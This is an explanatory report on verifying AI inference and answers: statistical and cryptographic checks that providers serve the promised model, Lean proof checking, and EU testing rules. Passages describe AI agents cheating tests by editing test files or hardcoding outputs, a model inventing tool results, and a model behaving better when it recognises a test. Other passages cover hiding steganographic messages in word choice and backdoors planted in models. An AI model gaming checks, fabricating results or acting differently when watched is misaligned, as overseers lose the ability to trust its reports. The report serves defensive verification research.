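Small faults take many tokens to detect because a slightly altered model still picks the same token more than 95 percent of the time.

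A test with an AUC close to 1 can also produce mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 batches, of which 10 are faulty, with a test that catches all 10 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest ones. The auditor would get about 110 alarms, of which about 100 would be false. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also calculate an AUC that counts only thresholds with a false alarm rate below 1 percent. For 4-bit weights, this stricter AUC is 0.977 at 300 tokens and 1.000 at 1,000 tokens.

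The wrong temperature is hard to detect here because the honest runs came from two types of GPU, and the difference between GPUs has about as large an effect as the fault. When the provider and the verifier used the same GPU type, software and number of GPUs, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the smallest faults.

Knowing the seed matters most when a provider cheats deliberately. Without it, a verifier can measure how probable the provider's tokens are on average according to the trusted copy. Karvonen and colleagues showed that a provider can defeat this test by running a 4-bit model and adjusting the temperature until the average matches the promised model's. The test then did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR, which uses the seed, still detected the 4-bit model.

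### An audit of five providers

At temperature zero there are no random numbers to recreate, so anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can check a provider that serves that model. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B and scored about 500,000 tokens from each company.

Groq's answers were very close to those of the 16-bit reference model. SiliconFlow's resembled those of an 8-bit version, which is what the company advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra probably had a harmless reason, because both placed an older system prompt before the user's message, so the model received different text. The audit could show that a provider's setup was different, but not whether the provider was lowering quality to save money.

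A dishonest provider could also evade spot checks of this kind by running the full model whenever a customer asks for temperature zero and a cheaper one otherwise. To prevent this, providers would have to publish how their software turns a seed into random numbers and let customers set the seed. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that providers of open-weight models adopt a common sampling method for this reason. They haven't yet tested the approach with speculative decoding, a common speedup in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them.

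### Fingerprints of the calculation

Tokens reveal little about the calculation behind them, because many slightly different calculations produce the same token. A model's activations, the thousands of numbers it computes for each token before the logits, reveal much more. They are too large to send to a verifier in full, so researchers compress them into fingerprints.

TOPLOC, an earlier method that Karvonen and colleagues describe, takes the 128 largest activations from the model's last hidden layer and encodes their positions and values as a polynomial to save space. The verifier runs the same text through a trusted copy of the model and checks whether the copy's largest activations are close to the provider's. TOPLOC uses a single threshold for all models, which Karvonen and colleagues found too coarse to detect quantization.

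In Activation-DiFR, the provider and the verifier generate the same random matrix *P* from a shared seed. The provider multiplies its list of activations *a* by *P*, which shrinks thousands of numbers to perhaps eight, and sends the result. The verifier does the same with its own activations *â* and computes the distance ‖*Pa* − *Pâ*‖. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, this kind of random compression roughly preserves distances, so activations that were far apart usually stay far apart. Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 using only two tokens.

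Fingerprints need to be much larger when the provider and verifier use different hardware. To detect an 8-bit cache in Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC of at least 0.999, Activation-DiFR needed 0.28 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 0.56 when both sides used H200 GPUs. When the provider used A100s instead, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 32.

Neither method checks how the provider chose the tokens. A provider could write any text, run the promised model over it and send perfect fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this would save no money because the provider still has to run the promised model. But running a model over finished text is several times faster than generating it, so a provider might save money by having a cheaper model write the answer. Song calls this "laundering" and requires a separate check of the sampling to prevent it.

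The provider's hardware and software also affect the scores. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average Token-DiFR score was close to 0 when an honest provider used H200s and 0.02 when it used A100s, the same as for an H200 with an 8-bit cache. An honest run with different serving software, from Hugging Face, scored 0.06, higher than the 0.05 for 4-bit weights. For the two smaller models, the type of GPU and software made almost no difference.

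Such a trace could help an auditor check a claim about which chips a provider uses, but it can also make a hardware difference look like another kind of fault. From a single token, Activation-DiFR separated runs with a wrong seed from honest runs with an AUC of 0.85, although the seed doesn't affect how the model computes activations for a given text. The detector probably picked up differences in hardware, since all the faulty runs used one setup and the honest runs came from several. Karvonen and colleagues describe this problem, and the AUC falls to 0.51, barely above chance, if the false alarm rate has to stay below 1 percent.

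### Tests that need only text

Customers of closed models have neither the weights nor the activations. They can still collect many answers and compare them with answers from a source they trust. Karvonen and colleagues describe a test of this kind that uses a measure of similarity between two texts, such as the share of characters that match. It computes

(*average similarity within the provider's answers*) + (*average within the trusted answers*) − 2 × (*average between the two groups*)

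If both groups come from the same model with the same settings, the expected result is zero. If the average similarity is 0.30 within each group but only 0.22 between groups, the result is 0.16, which suggests a different model or different settings. Another test generates about 100 trusted answers to each prompt and ranks the provider's answer among them. An honest provider's ranks should be spread evenly. This test could not reliably tell an 8-bit model from the original, whereas Token-DiFR could with a few thousand tokens.

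Verification is difficult mainly because honest providers also change their output. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists undocumented temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts among the causes. To detect a substituted model, it looks for a few answers that seem very unlikely under the promised one. Such answers appear when a provider sends a fraction of requests to a cheaper model, whereas a changed setting shifts all the answers a little.

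Resellers are easier to check because the original service is available for comparison. *KBF* (2026) identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge. Across 16 commercial services, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have made economic sense for a reseller, and raised no false alarm in 16 comparisons of a service with itself. Sixteen comparisons are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, since the true rate could be as high as 17 percent at 95 percent confidence. The method also can't show whether the original provider is running the model it advertises.

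*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that tests based only on a model's output or style are often not robust against realistic forms of model substitution. It verifies a model's identity using the summaries of the model's reasoning that some services provide.

### Proving the whole calculation

A cryptographic proof lets a customer check that a closed model produced an output without seeing the model's weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents such proofs as a defence against routing services that swap models and attackers who tamper with the text on its way to the user. It adds that they could help verify whether developers comply with limits on the pace of AI development.

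The provider begins by committing to the weights. It uses a hash function to turn each block of weights into a short code, hashes the codes in pairs, and repeats this until one code remains. The codes form a Merkle tree, and the final code is its root. If the provider publishes the root, it can't later change any weight without changing the root. To show that one block out of a million belongs to the tree, the provider has to reveal only that block and about 20 codes.

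For each answer, the provider must then prove that the committed weights turn the prompt into that text. The proof expresses this calculation as equations between polynomials, and the verifier tests them at random points instead of repeating the calculation. This works because two different polynomials agree at very few points. For example, *x*² and 3*x* − 2 are equal only when *x* is 1 or 2, so a test at a point chosen from a huge range would almost certainly expose a false claim that they are identical. A hash of the provider's commitments determines the random points, so the provider has to commit before it knows where the tests will be.

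*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains why this requires determinism. A proof deals with exact whole numbers, but the result of a floating-point calculation depends on the kernel and the batch. Sable therefore replaces the model with an integer version in which the inputs determine every rounding step and sampling decision. The customer contributes to the seed, so the provider can't choose a favorable one.

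Karvonen and colleagues considered cryptographic proofs impractical in 2025. At the time, an extrapolation from an earlier system gave 18 days of proving time for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, assuming a separate proof for every token. A year later, Sable proved a whole sequence of 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Solberg puts the cost of that proof at 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens.

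Anthropic and its academic partners released another system, FlashProve, in November 2026. The table draws on Solberg and on Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters, about 17 billion used per token) |
| Proving cost relative to running the model | 41–50× for the three models tested | 72–94× |
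| Size of one proof | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens |
| Time to check on one processor core | 19 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |
| What a proof covers | Every token, the sampling and the point where the answer stops | One token by default, chosen greedily |

The two overhead figures have different baselines. Solberg compares proving with running Sable's own integer model, while FlashProve's figure is relative to a fast commercial-style server. Sable doesn't hide the weights, and a closed model's would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so Solberg recommends the current version for open-weight models and auditors. FlashProve also has an optional policy that checks every token of an answer, but its criterion is looser than greedy choice. According to Solberg, FlashProve would accept an answer that the provider had cut short.

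Both systems' proofs apply to an integer model, which may behave differently from the original. On ordinary text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B and the 16-bit model ranked the same token highest at 86.3 percent of positions. Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general knowledge test and on GSM8K. A different top token at about one position in seven is a much larger change than rounding noise, so a developer would have to repeat safety tests on the integer version rather than assume the original's results still hold.

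The proofs also depend on correct software. FlashProve's developers used the proof assistant Lean to prove that its protocol is sound and hides the weights. But according to Pogorelec, Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe the same system.

### Proving a random part of it

Some newer methods check a small random sample of the calculation, which makes proofs much cheaper and the guarantee weaker. In the protocol of Anchuri and colleagues, the provider commits to all the activations it computed for an answer. The verifier picks a random number in the output and checks that it follows from the activations in the layer before it:

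*aⱼ* = φ(Σᵢ *wᵢⱼ aᵢ*)

Here *wᵢⱼ* are the committed weights and φ is a fixed function. The verifier then picks one of those earlier activations, checks it in the same way, and continues back to the input. Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking unconnected activations, but differences between models appeared mostly in the late layers, so many of those checks would have passed. By following a path, the verifier checks every layer.

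On Llama-2-7B, this cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds. The protocol can detect a model whose behaviour differs substantially from the promised one, but it doesn't rule out small changes. Its security depends partly on a conjecture that nobody can forge activations that pass the checks along most paths. The attacks that Anchuri and colleagues tried all failed, but somebody may find a better one. The protocol also reveals some information about the model.

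Another version is for customers who can ask two competing servers, at least one of them honest. If the servers disagree, the customer compares their results halfway through the calculation to find which half contains the first difference, then keeps halving that part until only one step is left to recompute. This takes about 20 rounds for a calculation with a million steps. The servers must be bitwise reproducible, because otherwise two honest ones could disagree over a rounding difference.

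Song's method is designed for closed models on ordinary floating-point servers. The provider commits to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. After each answer, it proves that randomly chosen parts of the calculation are correct to within the rounding error of a single operation. If a share σ of the work is bad, *k* random checks miss all of it with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. With σ = 0.5 and 105 checks, this is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. If a provider could prepare 2⁶⁴ different proofs and submit any whose checks missed the bad work, its chance of success would still be at most about 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹.

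By default, the guarantee applies only when at least half of the work is bad, so Song's verifier would still accept an answer if the provider skipped just under half of the calculation or replaced just under half of the tokens. Song argues that realistic cheating is cruder than this, since sending a request to a cheaper model makes almost every part of the calculation wrong. Lowering the threshold from half to a tenth would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation. The largest complete test so far used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds per proof, so it isn't yet clear how well the method works for commercial models.

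### Where bitwise determinism is required

| Method | What the verifier needs | Cost | What it detects | Bitwise determinism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rerun | Weights, prompt, seed, identical hardware and software | One rerun | Any change to the output | Required |
| Token-DiFR | Weights, prompt, and the seed unless the temperature is zero | One fast pass, nothing extra for the provider | Quantization, wrong seeds, many sampling faults | Helpful |
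| Activation-DiFR, TOPLOC | Weights, prompt, fingerprints from the provider | One fast pass and up to tens of bytes per token | Changes to the calculation but not to the sampling | Helpful |
| Text-only tests | Many answers and a trusted source to compare them with | Many queries | A different model, but often not mild quantization | Not required |
| Full cryptographic proof | A commitment and a proof | 41–94 times the cost of inference | Any departure from the integer model in the part covered | Required |
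| Random path of activations | Commitments to the weights and activations | Milliseconds | A substantially different model | Helpful |
| Two competing servers | One honest server | Two runs and a few rounds of comparison | Any wrong result | Required |
| Song's sampled proof | A commitment and a proof | 450 seconds for a very small model | Bad work above a set share | Not required |

Verification gives the strongest safety argument for bitwise reproducibility so far. A verifier can manage without it by using the tolerant methods, but must then judge a whole batch. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, about 4 tokens in 10,000 were ones that the verifier's copy would have excluded from sampling as too improbable. If these are spread evenly, an honest answer of 500 tokens has an 18 percent chance of containing at least one. An auditor who finds one such token therefore can't conclude that somebody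 tampered with the answer, though one would be enough on a bitwise reproducible system. This matters when a single answer is in dispute, because tampering can be as small as deleting the word "not" from medical advice.

Exact reproducibility would also leave less room for hidden messages. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that replaying answers with a known seed could expose steganography, in which an attacker smuggles information out through the choice of words. Suppose the check allows for rounding differences by accepting either of two tokens at 20 positions in each answer. An attacker could then hide 20 bits in each answer, or 2.5 megabytes in a million answers. If the seed and the input determine every token, the choice of tokens can't carry any extra information.

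### Why a verified answer can still do harm

Inference verification compares an output with a specification, so it can't reveal a fault in the specification. If Anthropic had checked its servers against a reference copy with the same faulty routine for finding the most probable tokens, both might have made the same mistakes. A commitment to a model's weights shows that nobody has changed them since, but it doesn't show whether the model learned something dangerous during training.

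The specification must also state who chooses the seed. If a harmful answer has a probability of 0.001, a provider that tries 1,000 seeds has a 63 percent chance of finding one that produces it. The provider could then publish that seed, and every check of the calculation would succeed.

Agents rely on information that no inference check covers. Song explicitly excludes the truth of what external tools return. If someone has altered a shop's order database to show that a missing parcel arrived, the promised model may refuse a refund, and the proof will still be valid.

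Most harmful answers do not require tampering. When GPT-5.4 invented tool results in real use, the replies came from the model users had been promised, so a perfect inference check would have passed them. Verification lets an auditor confirm that the deployed model is the one that was safety-tested. But if that model behaves better when it recognises a test, the auditor can confirm that the weights match and still be wrong about how it behaves in use.

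## Verifiable correctness: checking that an answer is right

People who rely on an answer can sometimes check it directly, whatever produced it, and for some problems this takes far less work than finding the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives the example of splitting a large number into its prime factors, which is hard, although anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them. For instance, one multiplication confirms that 8,633 is 89 × 97, which takes some searching to find.

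### A random check with a known error rate

Suppose a supplier multiplies two large matrices *A* and *B*, each with *n* rows and *n* columns, and returns a matrix *C* as the product. The customer could repeat the whole multiplication. Freivalds' test, named after the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, is much cheaper:

1. The customer tosses a coin *n* times to make a list *r* of zeros and ones.
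2. The customer multiplies *B* by *r*, then multiplies *A* by the result, which gives *A*(*Br*).
3. The customer multiplies *C* by *r* and compares the two results.
4. If they differ, *C* is wrong. If they match, the customer starts again with a new *r*.

A correct *C* always passes, because *A*(*Br*) equals (*AB*)*r*, but a wrong one may pass by luck. Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the supplier returns 51 in place of 50. If *r* is (1, 0), *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* are both (19, 43), and the error goes unnoticed. If *r* is (1, 1), *A*(*Br*) is (41, 93) but *Cr* is (41, 94). The check catches the error for two of the four possible lists *r*.

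Each round misses any wrong *C* with a probability of at most one half. If *C* is wrong, then *D* = *AB* − *C* has a nonzero entry in column *j* of some row. The round misses the error only if *Dr* is zero, which requires that row times *r* to be zero. Once all the other coin tosses are fixed, the *j*th toss determines whether the nonzero entry is added to the row's total. The two possible totals are equally likely and differ, so at most one of them is zero.

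After *k* independent rounds of checking, the probability of missing an error in the matrix product is at most 2⁻ᵏ, or about one in a million for *k* = 20. For two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, the schoolbook method of computing the product takes a trillion multiplications of single numbers, while 20 rounds of checking take 6 billion, about 170 times fewer.

Although the check uses random numbers, its guarantee holds for every wrong matrix, even one that the supplier designed to deceive. The supplier must not know the lists of random numbers in advance, because it could then construct a wrong matrix that passes all 20 rounds. A fixed, public seed would therefore make the test unreliable, but the customer can safely publish the seed after the check so that others can repeat it exactly. The arithmetic must also be exact, because rounding would force the customer to tolerate small differences.

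### Proofs that nobody needs to find again

Mathematical proofs can also be much harder to find than to check. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its system found that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds, even if the fluid starts at rest and the force on it is smooth. About 10,000 agents working at once solved the problem in 88 hours. They sent each other 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens.

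Nobody could repeat that search, because OpenAI's researchers moved agents over from other problems, passed ideas between groups, and switched to a newer version of the model partway through. But the proof can be checked without repeating the search, because GPT-6 Astra worked for another 17 hours to turn it into code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. As The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out, anyone can run that check without taking the company's word for the mathematics.

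Two systems can also give different answers that are both right. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP within hours of each other. Both concern the permanent of a matrix, which is similar to the determinant. For a matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. A computer can calculate the determinant quickly even for large matrices, and the proofs show that no formula-like procedure of additions and multiplications can do the same for the permanent.

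*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic proved the number of operations must grow at least as fast as exp(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) for some constant *c*, and that OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3. A fixed power *n*^*k* equals exp(*k* log *n*), so both bounds eventually exceed every fixed power of *n*. A reproducibility test would record a mismatch between the two papers, although both are correct.

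Faisal (2026) reported in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that no mathematician had checked Anthropic's 70-page paper by hand when the company released it. The Lean version has about 73,000 lines. Aaronson considers a Lean check considerably stricter than what journals normally demand.

### What Lean checks

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small component called the kernel does this by confirming that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, regardless of how the proof was found. For example, one rule combines a proof of "if P, then Q" with a proof of P to give a proof of Q. The kernel accepts the step only if P means the same in both places.

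A reviewer also lists the axioms, the statements that the proof assumes. Otherwise, a dishonest or careless author could add the theorem itself as an axiom and "prove" it in one line.

This system had a prominent test on November 20, 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed the same day that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker, nanoda, checked the whole proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64.

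Bitwise reproducibility was useful here for checking the proof rather than searching for it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same raw proof file. Sutherland published a hash of that file, so anyone can confirm they are checking the same proof as everyone else.

Checking a formal proof can still require a powerful computer. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the computer of the mathematician asked to examine it ran out of memory, so Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Writing formal proofs used to be a greater obstacle than checking them. Hales estimates that formally proving the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took 20 person-years, whereas Anthropic's system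 wrote the Fermat proof in 11 days.

### What people still have to read

Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. A Lean version that looks right allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

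That mistake would be discovered, because nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is accidentally too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author had typed a condition that no number meets, such as *n* being both at least 3 and at most 2, the theorem would be true only because it covers no cases. Lean would accept a proof of it, and only a reader would notice that it doesn't express Fermat's theorem.

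The code may also prove a different theorem from the one in the paper. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those, according to Xena, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it covered the main theorem.

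How much a person has to read depends on the theorem. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines, and its definitions come from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which experts have vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. A recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of new code. For the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry, the essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines. According to Xena, nobody was known to have carefully checked all of them.

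### When the checker is wrong

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an incorrect AI-assisted disproof that Lean accepted. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel had failed to check part of a definition. Kumar's code had also passed nanoda, which had a different bug. Its developers had fixed that bug a week before anyone reported the Lean bug, but Kumar had used an older version.

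Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubted that second checkers are worth the memory they use. Paulson knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and compared them to a spare car that breaks down along with the first. Two days later, however, de Moura, Lean's creator, reported that a cybersecurity model from OpenAI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. The mistakes came from a deliberate search for bugs rather than from anyone's proof, but they show that two separately written programs often fail in different places.

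Lean's developers went further and proved that a checker, con-leche, can't accept a contradiction. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner. The guarantee assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, notes that a bug in the compiler or in the software that runs con-leche could still cause a wrong result. The developers made a second version in another programming language, Rust, because the same bug is unlikely to exist in both.

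Another reason for the effort was that, as AI systems wrote longer proofs, some people worried an agent might look for a bug in the checker instead of proving the theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not having seen an agent do this without being asked.

### Tests and proofs for software

Con-leche is formally verified software, meaning that a proof covers its behaviour on every possible input. The developer first has to write a formal specification, which can be wrong in the same way as the statement of a theorem. If the task is to sort a list of invoices by date and the specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same invoices as the input.

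Models can already do much of this work. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 percent of tasks in Dafny, where an automatic prover fills in many steps; 44 percent in Verus, a tool for Rust; and 27 percent in Lean. Those models are more than a year old, and a system that can write con-leche would probably do much better. But the tasks supplied the specification, and writing it is often the hard part of a real project.

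Most developers rely on tests instead. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, so it shows nothing directly about other inputs. Tests can also be wrong, accepting bad programs or rejecting good ones.

SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of AI programming, had the second fault. In this benchmark, models try to fix real problems in open-source software, and hidden tests check the fixes. OpenAI stopped supporting it in February 2026. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives two reasons: models had been trained on some of the problems, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A test may, for instance, require an error message with wording that the task didn't specify.

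The two faults matter in different ways. A model that reproduces a fix from its training data has still given a correct answer, so the check works for that problem. But the result is a poor basis for predicting how the model will do on new problems.

The opposite error, accepting bad work, is more likely when an agent can influence the test. The agent might edit the test file, or write code that detects the test's inputs and returns the expected outputs.

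Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly and passes the tests on 10 others by cheating. Its operator sees 70 passes, and one in seven of them is false. Running the tests again on the same programs on a deterministic server would produce the same 70 passes, including the false ones. A pass from an agent that never cheats would be better evidence that the program is correct.

Even an honest agent can eventually pass a check with wrong work if it is allowed to keep trying. If a set of tests accepts 1 percent of wrong programs and an agent submits 200 different wrong ones, the chance that at least one passes is 87 percent, assuming that the errors are independent. With 20 fresh rounds of Freivalds' test for each attempt, the chance that at least one of 200 wrong matrices passes is at most about 1 in 5,000. The error bound for Freivalds' test holds for any wrong answer, while the 1 percent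 for the software tests is only an average over the wrong programs somebody happened to try.

### Answers without a complete checker

Most questions people ask language models have no formal specification of a correct answer. A patient who asks whether to see a doctor about a headache, or a manager who asks which of two candidates to hire, can't run a program to check the answer. Experts may disagree about the right answer, and the outcome may not be known for years, if ever.

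Parts of such answers can still be checked. For the agent that handles refunds, ordinary software can check whether the order exists, whether the customer returned it in time and whether the refund exceeds the price. It can't establish whether the parcel arrived damaged. Suzuki's automatic lookup of quotations also checks only part of an answer.

A program or a second model can compare each sentence of a summary with the original and flag those without support, but finding what the summary left out is harder. A summary of a drug leaflet could pass this check and still omit the warning about taking the drug with alcohol. Checking the final answer can also miss a false account of how the model reached it. In calculator hacking, for example, the sum may be right even though the search never took place.

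Many companies have a second model judge the answers of the first. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and that the judge catches 80 of them while rejecting 5 percent of the 900 right ones. It accepts 875 answers, of which 20 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 10 to 2.3 percent. But a judge trained on similar data may make the same mistakes as the first model. If it catches only 40 of the 100 wrong answers, the error rate among the accepted answers is 6.6 percent. To find out which case applies, the company must have people check a sample of the accepted answers, and those people may also be wrong when the answers are advice or hiring decisions.

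### Models trained to prove their answers

Where a checker exists, developers can train a model to satisfy it. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues call this a self-proving model in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024). The model gives an answer and then tries to prove to a fixed verification program that the answer is right.

Their experiment used the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. For 30 and 42 it is 6. The model supplies two extra numbers as a proof, here 3 and −2, because 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. The verifier checks that equation and checks that 6 divides both 30 and 42. These checks are enough because any number that divides both 30 and 42 must also divide 3 × 30 − 2 × 42, and so can't be larger than 6. If the model had answered 3, it could not have supplied a valid proof, because every sum of multiples of 30 and 42 is a multiple of 6.

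Amit and colleagues first trained a small model to imitate examples of accepted proofs. The model gave the right divisor about 99 percent of the time but proved it only about 60 percent of the time. Further training that rewarded the model when the verifier accepted its own proofs raised the proof rate to about 78 percent. When the examples included the intermediate steps of the calculation, the proof rate was about 96 percent.

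The model's success rate is an average, and it may be much lower for some kinds of input. But the verifier rejects wrong answers on every input, whatever the model does, so a user doesn't have to trust the model or know anything about its training. Somebody must first write a verifier for the task, however, so the difficulty with advice and summaries remains.

### What can be proved about a whole model

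A proof that one answer is right does not show that the next one will be. Guaranteeing a model's behaviour on all inputs is much harder, though it is sometimes possible for small networks with a precise specification. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, such as which advice a network would give across whole ranges of positions and speeds. Each network had only 300 artificial neurons in its hidden layers. Language models are vastly larger, and proving that one never gives harmful advice would require a formal definition of harmful advice, which nobody has.

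Another obstacle is theoretical. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a contractor to train a model for loan decisions. A dishonest contractor wants to be able to get any application approved by making a small change to the application.

In their first construction, the contractor adds a hidden check to the finished model. The model approves any loan application in which inconspicuous details, such as the last digits of several amounts, form a valid digital signature of the rest. Only the contractor has the secret key needed to make such signatures. As long as nobody can forge them, anyone else can query the model as often as they like without finding an input on which it differs from the honest version. However, the bank could discover the check by looking inside the model.

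The second construction withstands even that. It applies to a simple type of model whose training begins by drawing many random numbers. The contractor draws them from a distribution that looks like ordinary noise but contains a secret pattern, then runs the normal training procedure. An auditor with the complete model and all the training data can't efficiently distinguish the resulting model from one trained honestly, assuming that detecting certain hidden patterns in noisy data is as hard as cryptographers believe. A proof that the contractor ran the training code correctly would not help unless someone else had supplied the random numbers.

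The theorem doesn't show that any deployed language model has a backdoor, and its stronger version covers only simple models. Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues later partly extended the threat by building cryptographic triggers into transformers, the type of network behind current language models (*Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models*, 2024). Even testers who have the weights can't find an input that sets off the backdoor, although they might notice the unusual structure.

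*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2024) is more hopeful, showing that users can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. Suppose the right answer to *x* is always the remainder when 3*x* is divided by 101. A tampered model answers 0 for *x* = 17, where the right answer is 51. The user picks a random number, say 40, and asks about 40 and 57 (17 + 40) instead of 17. The model answers 19 and 70, and the user subtracts the first from the second to get 51. Each question on its own looks random, so the trigger almost never reaches the model.

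This works because right answers to different questions are related in a known way, so the method depends on the task. The paper proves its results for functions with a suitable mathematical structure. The right decisions on different loan applications aren't related in this way. Repeating a request doesn't help either, since a deterministic server would approve the contractor's signed application every time. A sound check of the individual answer does protect the user. The verifier that Amit and colleagues used would reject a wrong divisor even if it came from a model with a backdoor, but the bank has no comparable way to check whether a particular applicant should get a loan.

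## Laws, standards and audits: what reviewers ask for

A bank that uses a model for loan decisions has no program that can check whether each decision was right, but it must still answer to its supervisors. Lawmakers, standards bodies and supervisors have begun to set out what reviewers should receive in such cases. Most of their texts call for test results that others can repeat and records that others can inspect. Of the texts discussed here, only a draft for medicines factories requires identical answers to the same input.

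### Three qualities of a good test in the EU's code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet these duties. Independent experts wrote the code, and the EU published it on July 10, 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Commission could begin enforcing them a year later.

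The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires model tests to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity. It defines reproducibility as the ability to obtain "consistent" results with the same data, techniques, code and test conditions, so that others can confirm or improve on them.

This definition applies to the results of a test, which must be consistent but need not be identical. Suppose a developer reports that its model helped with 3 of 1,000 dangerous requests, and an outside team repeats the test and counts 5. The model may have worded every answer differently, but both counts fit the same underlying rate, so the result is statistically reproducible. If the outside team had counted 12, chance would be a less convincing explanation for the difference. The Code doesn't specify how large a difference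 is acceptable, so the developer and the outside team would have to agree on a margin before the test to avoid a dispute afterwards.

A developer can show reproducibility by having a third party repeat the test successfully, by giving the test data, code and computing environment to the AI Office (which supervises these models for the Commission), or by using public interfaces and tools. Each option lets someone else check the developer's claim, so the Code's "reproducibility" includes some of what this report calls verifiability.

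Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as possible within the test setting. The Code's examples of evidence include large samples, measures of statistical significance, and many reruns under different conditions, such as stronger prompts or weaker safeguards. Ten identical reruns on a deterministic server would not provide this evidence, because nothing would have changed between them.

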